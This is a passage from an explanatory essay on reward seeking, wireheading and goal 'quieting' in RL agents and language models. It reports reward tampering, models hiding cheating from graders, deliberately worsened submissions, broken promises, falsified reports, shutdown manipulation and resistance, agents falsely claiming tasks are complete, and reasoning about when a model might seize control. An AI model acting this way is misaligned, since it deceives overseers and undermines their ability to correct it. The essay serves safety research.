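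A relief-seeking agent whose needs keep coming back is in a similar position. Suppose its drive rises from 0 to 1, a meal brings it back to 0, and this repeats for ever. Its rewards are −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on. Discounting makes each loss weigh slightly more than the meal that follows, so with a discount of 0.99 a full agent's future is worth about −0.5. A hungry agent's future is worth about +0.5, but eating one meal and then switching off is worth 1, so that is its best policy if it has an off switch.

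This is quieting, and it follows directly from making relief the only reward. It may also explain why evolution is unlikely to produce a purely Hullian animal, although animals don't have an off switch as easy to use or painless as the one in the example.

### AI that seeks shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson propose making use of a preference for stopping by building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, then placing obstacles in the way. For instance, developers could lock the shutdown button in a safe that the AI could open on its own only by breaking the codes, and offer it access in return for useful work. The AI would have a reason to work until it learned to hack. It would then open the safe and shut itself down, which would alert the developers that it had acquired a dangerous ability. Martin and colleagues had tentatively suggested something similar.

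Shutdown is the goal such an AI is working toward, so it would not be quieting itself by pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this goal is unusually safe from entrenchment, because an AI that has shut down can't go on checking its results as one that has made paperclips can.

They suggest training the AI by rewarding it whenever it presses a shutdown button. But they see that the AI might come to care about the button instead of shutdown, a difficulty Turner would recognise. The AI would then have a reason to disconnect the button and keep pressing it.

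The main objection comes from Nate Soares and colleagues, who argued in 2015 that an AI that wants to be shut down will manipulate people into doing it. Commenters on an earlier draft of Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown-Seeking AI* made the objection more strongly. When a task is hard, the AI may find it much easier to get shut down by doing something terrible than by finishing the work. People naturally defend themselves against a dangerous machine by turning it off. This deters an AI that wants to make staples, because it can't make them while it is off, but it gives a shutdown-seeking AI what it wants.

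In the draft, Goldstein and Robinson replied that manipulation would do little harm, because it would end with the AI shut down. The published version relies more on good design. If an AI meant to draw cute animals starts producing disturbing pictures so that someone will turn it off, the developers can replace it with a version that would reach shutdown more slowly by misbehaving than by working. They might respond to bad behaviour by cutting the AI's computing power until it is barely running and can do little to hasten its shutdown.

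This is a reasonable answer for disturbing pictures, where a failure does little harm and the developers can learn from it, but a poor one for an AI whose first attempt to provoke people does serious and lasting damage. Goldstein and Robinson also mention that an AI might regard every copy of itself as itself, and try to destroy the world to make sure none is left running. Their fallback is to use shutdown-seeking systems only during development, which avoids manipulation by deployed systems but also removes the alarm from them.

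Other researchers want an AI that neither blocks its shutdown nor causes it, the standard used in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). This is difficult because, as the arithmetic above shows, an agent that maximises reward is indifferent to shutdown only if the rest of its future is worth exactly as much as being off. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes theorems with a similar conclusion, that agents meeting fairly modest conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so.

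### Reward as evidence about a goal

In all these examples the agent wants the number. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that assumes there is a true goal it doesn't know, and treats the number as evidence of what that goal is. A chess program of this kind would use its rewards to work out that people want it to win. It would have no obvious reason to fake them, because a fake reward would give it no information about what people want.

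Everitt and Hutter show that this is not enough. Suppose the agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that its goal is to win, so that losing is worth −1, and a one-third chance that its goal is to lose, so that losing is worth +1. A neutral result is worth 0 either way. If the agent loses honestly, the expected value is

2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3

so it should settle for the neutral result. But suppose it loses on purpose and also fixes its sensor to read +1. If it takes the reading at face value, a reward of +1 after a loss proves that losing was the goal all along. It now believes that it has fully succeeded, and it values the plan at 1. The agent still wireheads, by arranging the evidence so that its goal turns out to be an easy one.

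Everitt and Hutter's solution is to restrict the agent's actions. Before acting, the agent predicts the reward it will see in two ways. One prediction uses its knowledge of how the world and its sensors work, and the other uses its beliefs about the goal. It may take an action only if the two predictions agree. For the rigged loss, the first prediction is +1 with certainty, but the second gives +1 only a one-third chance, so the action is forbidden. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change your belief about whether there is milk, although seeing milk should, and this rule forbids holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

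Under this restriction, the agent provably values an action only by its expected effect on the world, given its current beliefs about the goal. The restriction still permits some kinds of tampering, but the agent gains nothing from them. In a toy simulation with 20 possible states and 10 candidate goals, an ordinary reward-seeking agent always chose a state that faked the highest reward. The restricted agent learned which goals were likely, and under most settings its permitted actions included no tampering.

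Like Tomasik's mother, this agent judges a plan by what it cares about now. Unlike an agent that froze its present beliefs about the goal, it can still learn. The method depends on rewards that carry information from outside the agent, unlike the self-assigned grades that Africa and Ting proved can favour wireheading. It also requires the two sets of predictions to agree whenever the sensors are working, and Everitt and Hutter offer only partial methods for achieving that. Their proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and they leave longer tasks as an open problem.

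## Experiments with small reinforcement-learning agents

A real agent may learn a much worse policy than the best one for its reward. In a November 2026 study, Metoyer gave artificial agents a reward like Hull's and a button that reset their needs. The agents kept their needs close to zero and failed at tasks that the same reward favoured completing.

### Three needs and a reset button

The agents move around small grid worlds. The main task, DoorKey, gives an agent 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal square. KeyCorridor gives it 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The agent sees only a seven-by-seven patch of squares. It can turn left or right, move forward, pick something up, drop it, open or close a door, or take an action called "done", which normally does nothing.

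Finishing the task earns almost 1 point if the agent is quick and 0.1 if it uses all the time. The agent also earns a reward for relieving three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows slightly with every step, to a maximum of 1. Drive is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at

0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.75

and the reward is the amount by which drive falls. Picking up the key at the start brings the second need to zero and earns about 0.25. A new view takes only 0.1 off the first need and earns about 0.09. Because the sum telescopes, an agent can never collect more than 0.75 from relief in one attempt.

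For the tampering experiments, Metoyer turned "done" into a reset button that sets all three needs to zero, so an agent that presses it immediately earns the full 0.75 in one step. He trained the agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, for two million steps per run. He counted a run as solved if the agent completed at least 90 per cent of its attempts near the end of training.

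He tried two speeds of need growth. He also switched on and off a common option that rescales the algorithm's learning signals to a standard size. These are the results for DoorKey:

| Steps for a need to grow from 0 to 1 | Rescaling | Solved with the button | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
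| 40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In total, agents solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs with the button and 71 of 80 without it. They solved KeyCorridor in 0 of 20 runs with the button and 20 of 20 without it.

Relief was a useful reward as long as the agents could not reset it. With the task reward alone and rescaling on, 11 of 20 runs solved DoorKey. Adding the relief reward with slow-growing needs raised this to all 20. Then adding the button cut it to 1.

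### Satisfied agents that had not learned the task

When Metoyer replayed the trained DoorKey agents, their average drive was between 0.018 and 0.043, depending on the setting. They collected 93 to 96 per cent of the available relief. This looks like a small-scale case of the Lebowski theorem, with agents that found an easy way to relieve their needs and left the work undone.

But the reward favoured finishing the task. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75, however often it presses the button. One that presses at the start and then walks to the goal in 17 steps, a typical shortest route, earns about 0.75 for relief and 0.98 for the task. On each of 200 sampled layouts, Metoyer found a route worth at least 1.46 after discounting, while the trained agents typically earned about 0.7. He also calculated the exact best policy for a simplified grid. It pressed the button once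 if needs grew slowly and twice if they grew quickly, and it reached the goal in both cases.

These calculations assume that the agent can see the whole grid, but the trained agents could see only part of it. This limited view is unlikely to explain the failure, since agents without the button usually learned DoorKey with the same view.

The trained agents with the button had not settled into rest either. Their choices stayed close to random. On a standard measure of randomness, which has a maximum of 1.95 for seven actions, the typical agent with the button scored between 1.84 and 1.94, depending on the setting, while agents without it scored between 0.07 and 1.14. Those with the button wandered for over 600 steps per attempt and usually picked up the key, but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent of attempts. An agent that preferred to rest could have stood still and pressed "done"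 at every step. A random agent presses it on 14 per cent of steps. The trained agents pressed "done" on 6 to 10 per cent of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19 to 27 per cent when needs grew quickly.

Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that the button made relief so easy that the agents learned little from it. A random agent presses it about 91 times in 640 steps, which probably keeps its needs low before it has learned anything. The goal reward is rare by comparison, and frequent small rewards for pressing may obscure it. The training records fit this account. Of the 80 agents, 79 reached the goal by chance at least once, and 77 of those still failed. Only 7 of the 77 had begun to succeed regularly before getting worse, so most of the agents had never learned the task they seemed to have abandoned.

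The study therefore partly supports the prediction that quieting appears where designers build reward as relief. The agents had low goal pressure while their goal was unmet, but they did not choose rest over work. A better learner would have pressed the button and then finished the task, which counts against the idea that greater capability makes quieting more likely, at least for this reward.

The result depends on Metoyer's decision to add a separate task reward to the relief reward. Because of it, an agent with no needs still gained by reaching the goal, much as an animal with no drive can still act in Spence's version of Hull's formula. If relief had been the only reward, an agent could have earned the maximum by pressing at every step, and reaching the goal would have earned it nothing.

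### The price of a press

Metoyer then added a penalty for each press. With a penalty of 0.01, 3 of 20 runs solved DoorKey. With a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did, although they learned more slowly than agents without a button. On the simplified grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty reaches about 0.011, because the agent can get most of the same relief by doing the task.

He had expected the penalty of 0.1 to fail. Before training, he registered a prediction that about 3 runs would solve the task at this penalty and that most agents would keep pressing. Altogether, 9 of his 23 hypotheses failed.

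The experiments also failed to support Metoyer's idea that growing needs might speed up learning by creating a kind of urgency. Agents whose needs grew back over 160 steps took a median of about 312,000 steps to solve DoorKey for the first time, compared with 283,000 for agents whose needs never grew back. The relief reward seems to have helped because agents received it once for each useful action, such as picking up the key.

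Metoyer did correctly predict that a need to explore would motivate exploration only weakly. Agents with only that need solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs when the need grew very slowly and in none when it grew faster. Agents given a simple bonus for unfamiliar views did better, solving it in 17 runs.

The experiments cover two small tasks and one learning algorithm, with nearly the same settings throughout. One setting gives agents a small bonus for varied behaviour, and Metoyer considers it the most important one he left untested, because his agents ended up so close to random. The agents also had the button from the first step of training, when they knew nothing about the task. This conflicts with Turner's advice to keep a reward button out of reach until the agent understands the consequences. The study therefore provides little evidence about an agent that learns its task first and discovers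 the button later.

### Picking up the same key again and again

In DoorKey, some of the agents without a button went wrong in another way, repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again because each pick-up relieved a need. With rescaling on, no agent did this when needs took 160 steps to grow from 0 to 1, but 9 of 20 did at 40 steps and 18 of 20 did at 30. With rescaling off, none did at either speed Metoyer tested.

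This behaviour did not even relieve the agents' needs well. It kept the need to pick things up fairly low, but the needs to see new views and open doors stayed close to their maximum. In a group whose needs grew even faster, agents ended each attempt with more drive than they started with, and their total reward for relief was between −1.54 and −1.27.

These agents are good evidence for the prediction that agents are drawn to what preceded reward rather than to the absence of pressure. They kept repeating an act that had brought relief, even though it left them with two large unmet needs. Metoyer expected the same in KeyCorridor, but the habit was temporary. Early in training, agents picked up the key as often as 8 to 28 times per attempt. By the end they typically picked it up once or twice, and every run solved the task.

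An older racing agent was just as active. The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021) describes how researchers in 2016 rewarded the agent for collecting items along a course. It learned to skid in an endless circle, collecting items without finishing the race.

### Curious agents and the noisy TV

Metoyer compares his button to a television that earlier researchers used to distract curious agents. Artificial curiosity is an extra reward for encountering something unexpected. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested a version in which the agent predicts the result of each action and its reward is the size of its error. As the agent learns about a place, its predictions improve and it gets less reward there, so it has a reason to move on.

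Burda and colleagues trained agents with this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, mostly video games. One version of the curious agent scored more points than a random agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games, although it was not trained on points. Another got through more than 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that the game software malfunctioned. The agents also avoided dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, where they could already predict almost everything.

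These agents behaved rather like Butler's monkeys at the window, but their designers had supplied the curiosity. In another experiment, the only reward was in the farthest room of a nine-room maze. Agents without curiosity never found it, while those with curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. This supports the prediction that artificial agents explore without need only where training gives them a reason to.

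Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. The agent can't predict which picture will come next, so its prediction error stays high however long it watches. The television drastically slowed learning, though in long runs some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably.

The problem was already known in theory, and *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains that an agent with this kind of curiosity gets the most total reward by watching the television, but Metoyer's agents earned less than half the reward they could have. A better learner would have escaped his button, though it might also have found the television sooner.

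The agent controls the television, which is a source of reward, so the experiment also bears on the prediction that agents stay active after they capture their reward. An agent watching the television would have to keep changing channels. It would also be seeking out uncertainty, which Berlyne thought curious animals wanted to reduce.

One remedy, also proposed in 1991, is closer to Berlyne's view. The agent's reward is the improvement in its predictions:

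reward = error before learning − error after learning

Rewarding an agent for reducing its prediction error has the same form as Hull's reward, with prediction error in place of drive. Random pictures should then earn no reward, because the error never falls. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a current version of this approach. The basic version is still unreliable. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports a test in a simulated world where some squares were random. Agents rewarded for raw error failed completely. Those rewarded for each immediate improvement did better, but after 35,000 steps their average prediction error was 2.94, higher than the 2.35 of agents that moved at random. A more elaborate measure of improvement worked much better.

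### Snakes and a drug

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to produce something like addiction in agents that play Snake. In this game a snake eats seeds, grows longer with each one, and dies if it hits a wall or itself. The researchers added a "drug" that gave a larger immediate reward than a seed but also made the snake grow faster, which made the rest of the game harder. They called an agent addicted if it pursued such short-term rewards at the expense of its long-term total reward.

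They tested two drugs with 20 training runs each. The weaker drug was worth 1.5 seeds and added four squares to the snake, while the stronger one was worth six seeds and added eight squares. Both groups of agents scored lower than a third group, for which the drug had no effect.

The agents ate only slightly more drugs than seeds, which is weak evidence of addiction. An agent that ate whatever was nearest might have done the same. Behzadan and colleagues did not consider the difference significant. They also derived a formula for when addiction must occur, and state that the stronger drug met its conditions. On their eight-by-eight board, however, the formula requires a drug worth more than 55 seeds.

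The drug in Snake also differed from the one in the theory of addiction they started from, because it had a fixed value that an agent could learn to predict accurately. In the theory, a drug always produces a positive prediction error, whatever the user has learned to expect. If that error is at least 5 units per dose and the learner corrects its prediction by a tenth of the error, the predicted value rises by at least 0.5 with each dose, without limit.

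The experiment supports, at most, the prediction that agents are drawn to what preceded reward. It cannot test whether they would come to rest, because the snake never stops moving.

### Agents that pause or end a game

Burda and colleagues note that game-playing agents with negative rewards try to finish each round as quickly as possible. Martin and colleagues had proved that this is the best policy for an ideal agent. Conversely, an agent that earns a point for every moment it stays alive can get a high score in the game Breakout with no other reward. These cases support the prediction that agents quiet their goals when stopping ends their losses.

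In the game Road Runner, agents learn to get themselves killed at a precise moment because this lets them replay part of an easy level for extra points (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017, *Trial without Error*).

An agent that appears idle may likewise be collecting reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses a 2018 experiment on *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The reward came from a program that had learned to estimate it, and that program gave points for situations that usually come shortly before success, such as being at the top of the ladder. The agent climbed there and stayed indefinitely, because completing the level would have ended the game and stopped the reward. It was drawn to a place that had come to signal reward, as the animal experiments would lead us to expect, although to an observer it would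 seem to have lost interest in its goal.

Researchers still come across such surprises. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour, most of them new and told by the scientists involved. They include game-playing agents that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to feign success. People are more likely to remember and submit surprising stories, so the collection shows what can happen but not how often.

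The program that paused Tetris chose its moves by search, not reinforcement learning. It tried many sequences of button presses and picked those that raised certain numbers in the game's memory. It played Tetris very badly and paused just before the next piece would have ended the game. The program also paused Bubble Bobble, a game about trapping monsters in bubbles, when its character was in trouble. It waited for about a thousand frames while it searched for a way out, then resumed the game and quickly killed three monsters.

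## Language models trained with reward

A language model first learns to predict a vast amount of text and later goes through reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually another program, scores its work. Unlike Metoyer's agents, it has been trained on text about tests, scores and ways of cheating before it receives any reward, so it is a better subject for studying what an informed agent does with a shortcut.

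### Models that grade their own work

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting prove that tampering is the best policy if rewards run from 0 to 1, a tampering action that always yields 1 is available at every step, and honest actions yield less than 1 on average.

Suppose the best honest action earns a reward of 0.8, tampering earns 1 per step, and the discount factor is 0.9. Tampering for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Working honestly for one step and then tampering for ever is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8. For any discount factor and any honest reward below 1, taking one honest step first lowers the total by the difference between 1 and the honest reward, so the agent does better to tamper at once.

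The proof assumes no risk of getting caught. If each act of tampering carried a 5 per cent chance that someone would notice and end all reward, tampering for ever would be worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 6.9, which is less than the 8 that steady honest work would be worth. The agent in the proof also has no reason to rest, since it has to tamper again at every step to collect the next reward.

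Africa and Ting then trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic, or summarised news articles in one sentence. In the first condition, the reward was an outside score for the answer. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds.

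When its own grade was the reward, Llama learned to give its summaries almost full marks. Its reward reached about 0.95, while its outside score was about 0.05. When the outside score was the reward, both were about 0.20. Across the experiment, self-grades for summaries exceeded outside scores by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not, so control of the reward accounts for roughly 0.37. Some of the remaining 0.55 may not be overconfidence, because the outside score measured how much wording a summary shared with a reference summary, and a good summary can share little. For film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, self-grades exceeded outside scores by about 0.20 when they determined the reward, and the difference was close to zero or negative when they did not.

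This is wireheading, and it also looks like quieting because Llama mostly abandoned the task. But when the grade was the reward, a model that gave itself full marks earned the same whether its summaries were superb or nonsense. Mistral still scored 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, probably because it could already add and the reward didn't discourage correct answers. Both models kept producing answers and grades throughout training. They had learned to repeat what preceded reward, which in this case was a high grade.

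### Following the grader

Models can also learn to tamper with their reward without being given direct control of it. In 2024 Denison and colleagues reported that training language models on tasks they could game led to tampering with the reward itself. Newer models cheat in more elaborate ways, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes several cases. When the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worsened solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Both models kept working after they found a shortcut, using it to produce something for a grader, and Claude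 Mythos did extra work to hide its cheating.

If a model's users and its grader want the same thing, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour alone whether it is seeking the grader's approval. For example, a model that uses double quotation marks in its code might be trying to please its users or its grader.

Højmark and colleagues separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents describing a world where the grader rewards double quotation marks and the company's leaders prefer single ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the first copy uses double quotation marks in its code more often than the second, the model is following the grader. The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority. It usually identified the right one, though it was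 less reliable for a model trained to please users.

They then applied it to four copies of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later copies sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the grader conflicted with users, company leaders or a fictional European law. When the conflict did not involve the grader, behaviour changed much less. The trend toward the grader was strong on some tasks and uncertain on others.

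Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could then complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

| Copy of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

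The late copy had a rate close to 87 per cent before it read any of the documents, so it had apparently been acting as though finishing was what counted. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

The result bears directly on quieting, because the honest course in the promise test was to stop and admit that the task could not be finished. This gave the late copy an easy and respectable way to give up, but when it believed that its grader rewarded finishing, it usually broke its promise and carried on. In this test, a stronger pull toward reward made the model less likely to stop.

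Training a model to cheat also made its behavior depend more on its beliefs about the grader. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, on coding tasks where it learned to edit the tests it was supposed to pass. On short programming problems, the average difference between copies with opposite beliefs about the grader was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating one. In another model, Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the difference only from 2 points to 15.

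These findings bear on whether reward becomes a trained agent's aim, because they show that at least some language models represent their grader and act on what they believe about it. Steering Claude Fable 5 away from its internal representation of the grader lowered the reward it earned in training, so the representation had some effect on its behavior. But the experiments cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid modification, and a model may care about graders in coding tasks but hardly at all in ordinary conversation. The evidence of growth over training also comes from a single run. None of the experiments offered the models a way to escape grading altogether, which an agent seeking relief might have preferred to a good grade.

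### Agents that hand in unfinished work

Agents that declare a task finished too soon are the best candidates for quieting. An agent built on a language model normally ends a task itself, by submitting a final answer or calling a function that closes the job. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) reports that on the benchmark AutoLab, 65.6 per cent of runs ended because the agent stopped, with a median of 32 per cent of the budget used. On the benchmark FrontierSWE, which has a 20-hour limit, 77.4 per cent of runs ended early.

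Limits on length can't explain these endings, but some similar ones happen because the agent can't do the task. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents act on behalf of patients. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 ended when the agent called "finish" with required work still open, and only 219 reached the limit on actions. Almost all of the early finishers had done some work, and agents often reported that a case was complete when it was not. But they fell short mainly because they never found the route to a solution. An agent may stop just because it sees nothing useful left to try, whatever its goals are.

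Lack of skill is a less complete explanation for the failures in *SkillHorizon* (2026), because Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash could evidently do the same sort of work in smaller amounts. It succeeded on 78.6 per cent of tasks with a workload of 64,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), but on only 8.1 per cent of tasks with a workload of a million. In 83 per cent of the failed long runs that the researchers measured, it submitted a final answer with less than a quarter of its goals met and more than half its allowance left. It may have lost track of how much work remained, which would be another kind of inability.

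GPT-5.6 Sol also stopped early in *SkillHorizon*, where 746 of its 855 failures ended with an answer it had chosen to submit. But on 50 finance tasks, its success rate changed markedly when the researchers ran it in Codex, a different program for supplying a model with tools and instructions. Because the program can affect results this much, we should be cautious about attributing a general tendency to give up to the model itself.

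*Long-Horizon Scaling* found that each doubling of the time since an agent's last improvement cut its odds of stopping by roughly 35 to 40 per cent. If agents stopped to escape fruitless effort, they should have become more likely to stop as that time grew. They usually stopped after handing in work, even though the last submission was a new best less than a third of the time. Agents may have learned this in training, where handing in work is often the last thing they do before the reward arrives. If so, early stopping is another case of agents repeating what preceded reward, and we don't need a wish for relief to explain it.

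Early stopping also doesn't seem to increase steadily with capability. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) asked older models to build whole software projects, and counted a stop as early if the agent called "finish" within 100 rounds. Qwen3-Thinking did this in 49 per cent of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 in none, while GPT-5 never declared itself finished in 84.5 per cent of tasks. Yet the newer GPT-5.5 was among the quickest to stop on AutoLab, at a median of 21 per cent of its budget. The benchmarks differ, but because the tendency reversed between two models from the same company, it looks more like a product of training and test conditions than a general effect of intelligence.

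That leaves the false reports of completion. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long jobs at a computer's command line, attributes many early exits to weak checking. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished is like a cleaning robot with a smear on its lens that hides the stain, and its goal pressure ends by mistake. An agent that knows the work is unfinished but reports it complete may be trying to fool its grader, which is reward hacking. An agent would be quieting its goal if it avoided checking because a check might reveal more work.

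An experimenter could try to tell these apart by showing the agent a step it had missed, confirming that it could do the step, and letting it either continue or stop with no effect on its score. An agent that had made a mistake should continue. If it stopped anyway, that would be a much better example of quieting than any of the early finishes above, although the agent might still have learned to stop because its training penalized every extra step.

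### Agents that keep going

Other agents work for a long time without giving up. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, runs lasted an average of 89 minutes and 239 rounds. The best of 17 models passed only 28.3 per cent of the tasks. However, agents often failed because they ran out of time after making partial progress, which is the opposite of quieting their goals. In the enlarged *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 37 of 77 tasks.

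The broadest evidence from everyday use is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report published in November on how the company's researchers use agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents completed 46 per cent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. These figures count only tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in.

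If more capable agents were more inclined to quiet their goals, we would expect success rates to fall, unless gains in skill were hiding the effect. But the rise is weak evidence about persistence, because researchers changed which tasks they gave the agents, and a success rate reflects ability as much as persistence. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Such a large gap between kinds of work suggests that skill limits these agents more than willingness does.

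People also supply some of the persistence. In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. A person who tells a stalled agent to try again provides some of the persistence that would otherwise come from goal pressure.

*Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, a 2026 paper by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish cited by Højmark and colleagues, is more direct evidence against the idea that agents would stop altogether. An agent that sought only relief would have no reason to resist shutdown.

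### Paying a model what it wants

If some models do want high scores, developers could give them the scores, as Redwood Research proposes. Developers would first look for a guaranteed benefit that the model values about as much as a 99 per cent chance of whatever easily provided thing it wants most. They would then provide that benefit after every task unless they caught the model undermining their control, perhaps adding a little more for good work. For a model that wants reward, the benefit could be a top score that the developers use to compute a training update, which they never apply to the copy in use.

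A model whose wants are all easy to satisfy should then try to seize control only if its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will satisfy them. If it is 90 per cent confident, the threshold is about 89 per cent. Redwood also hopes that a model sure of its score would stop gaming it, especially in work that people can't easily check, such as safety research.

The proposal describes its own drawbacks. Wanting a high score may be what keeps a model working after its code has failed the tests for the tenth time, so a satisfied model might give up sooner. Developers could train the effort back in, but the training might leave the model dissatisfied with rewards that used to be enough. Meeting a model's easily satisfied wants could also give worse ones more influence over its behavior. If nine-tenths of a model's unintended motivation is a wish for reward and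 the rest is a wish for power, then satisfying the wish for reward leaves the wish for power to drive the model's unintended behavior.

It may also be hard to find out what a model wants. When Redwood tried a version of the procedure in two chats with Claude 4.6 Opus, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. In one chat it reluctantly chose a donation to charity, and in the other it chose neither option. A model might conceal a wish for reward because it expects disapproval, or it might doubt that the developers will keep their promise.

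Redwood answers the worry about laziness by arguing that a model that cared only about reward should work as hard as ever for the bonus. A model whose effort collapses probably does not pursue reward systematically enough to try to take over to get it. This is somewhat reassuring about danger, but a lazy model would not be much help with safety research.

The hope that models will game their scores less depends on the comparison with hunger, but Olds's rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus were not sated by current as they would be by food. A language model has no bodily signals to make a score less appealing, unless training produces something similar. A food cue can also make a full rat start eating, and a poorly guarded set of tests might similarly prompt a model to cheat when its score is already safe.

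However, the proposal may work even if models do not become sated as animals do. If the guaranteed score is the highest possible, cheating cannot raise it, however strongly reward still motivates the model. Shizgal's rats soon stopped running for current once the lever no longer delivered any. If models behave similarly, they should cheat less when cheating gains them nothing. The bonus for good work leaves them something to gain, so it could sustain the cheating. Redwood suggests dropping the bonus for models that would be helpful without it.

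The experiments with false beliefs give this version some support, because they show that a model's beliefs about its grader can change its behavior. But the promise can work only if the model believes it and is cheating for the sake of the score. A model that has learned to skip difficult tests automatically may keep skipping them whatever it is offered, and Redwood expects some reward hacking to be hardwired in this way.

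Redwood offers arguments for the proposal but no experiment showing that satisfied models cheat less. Developers could test this by assuring a model known for cheating that its score was safe, then counting how often it still cheated and how often it left work unfinished. If it cheated less but worked as hard as before, it had wanted the score but hadn't needed that desire to keep working. If its effort also fell, the desire had been driving its work, much as hunger drives behavior in Hull's theory, and satisfying it had removed some of the model's motivation.
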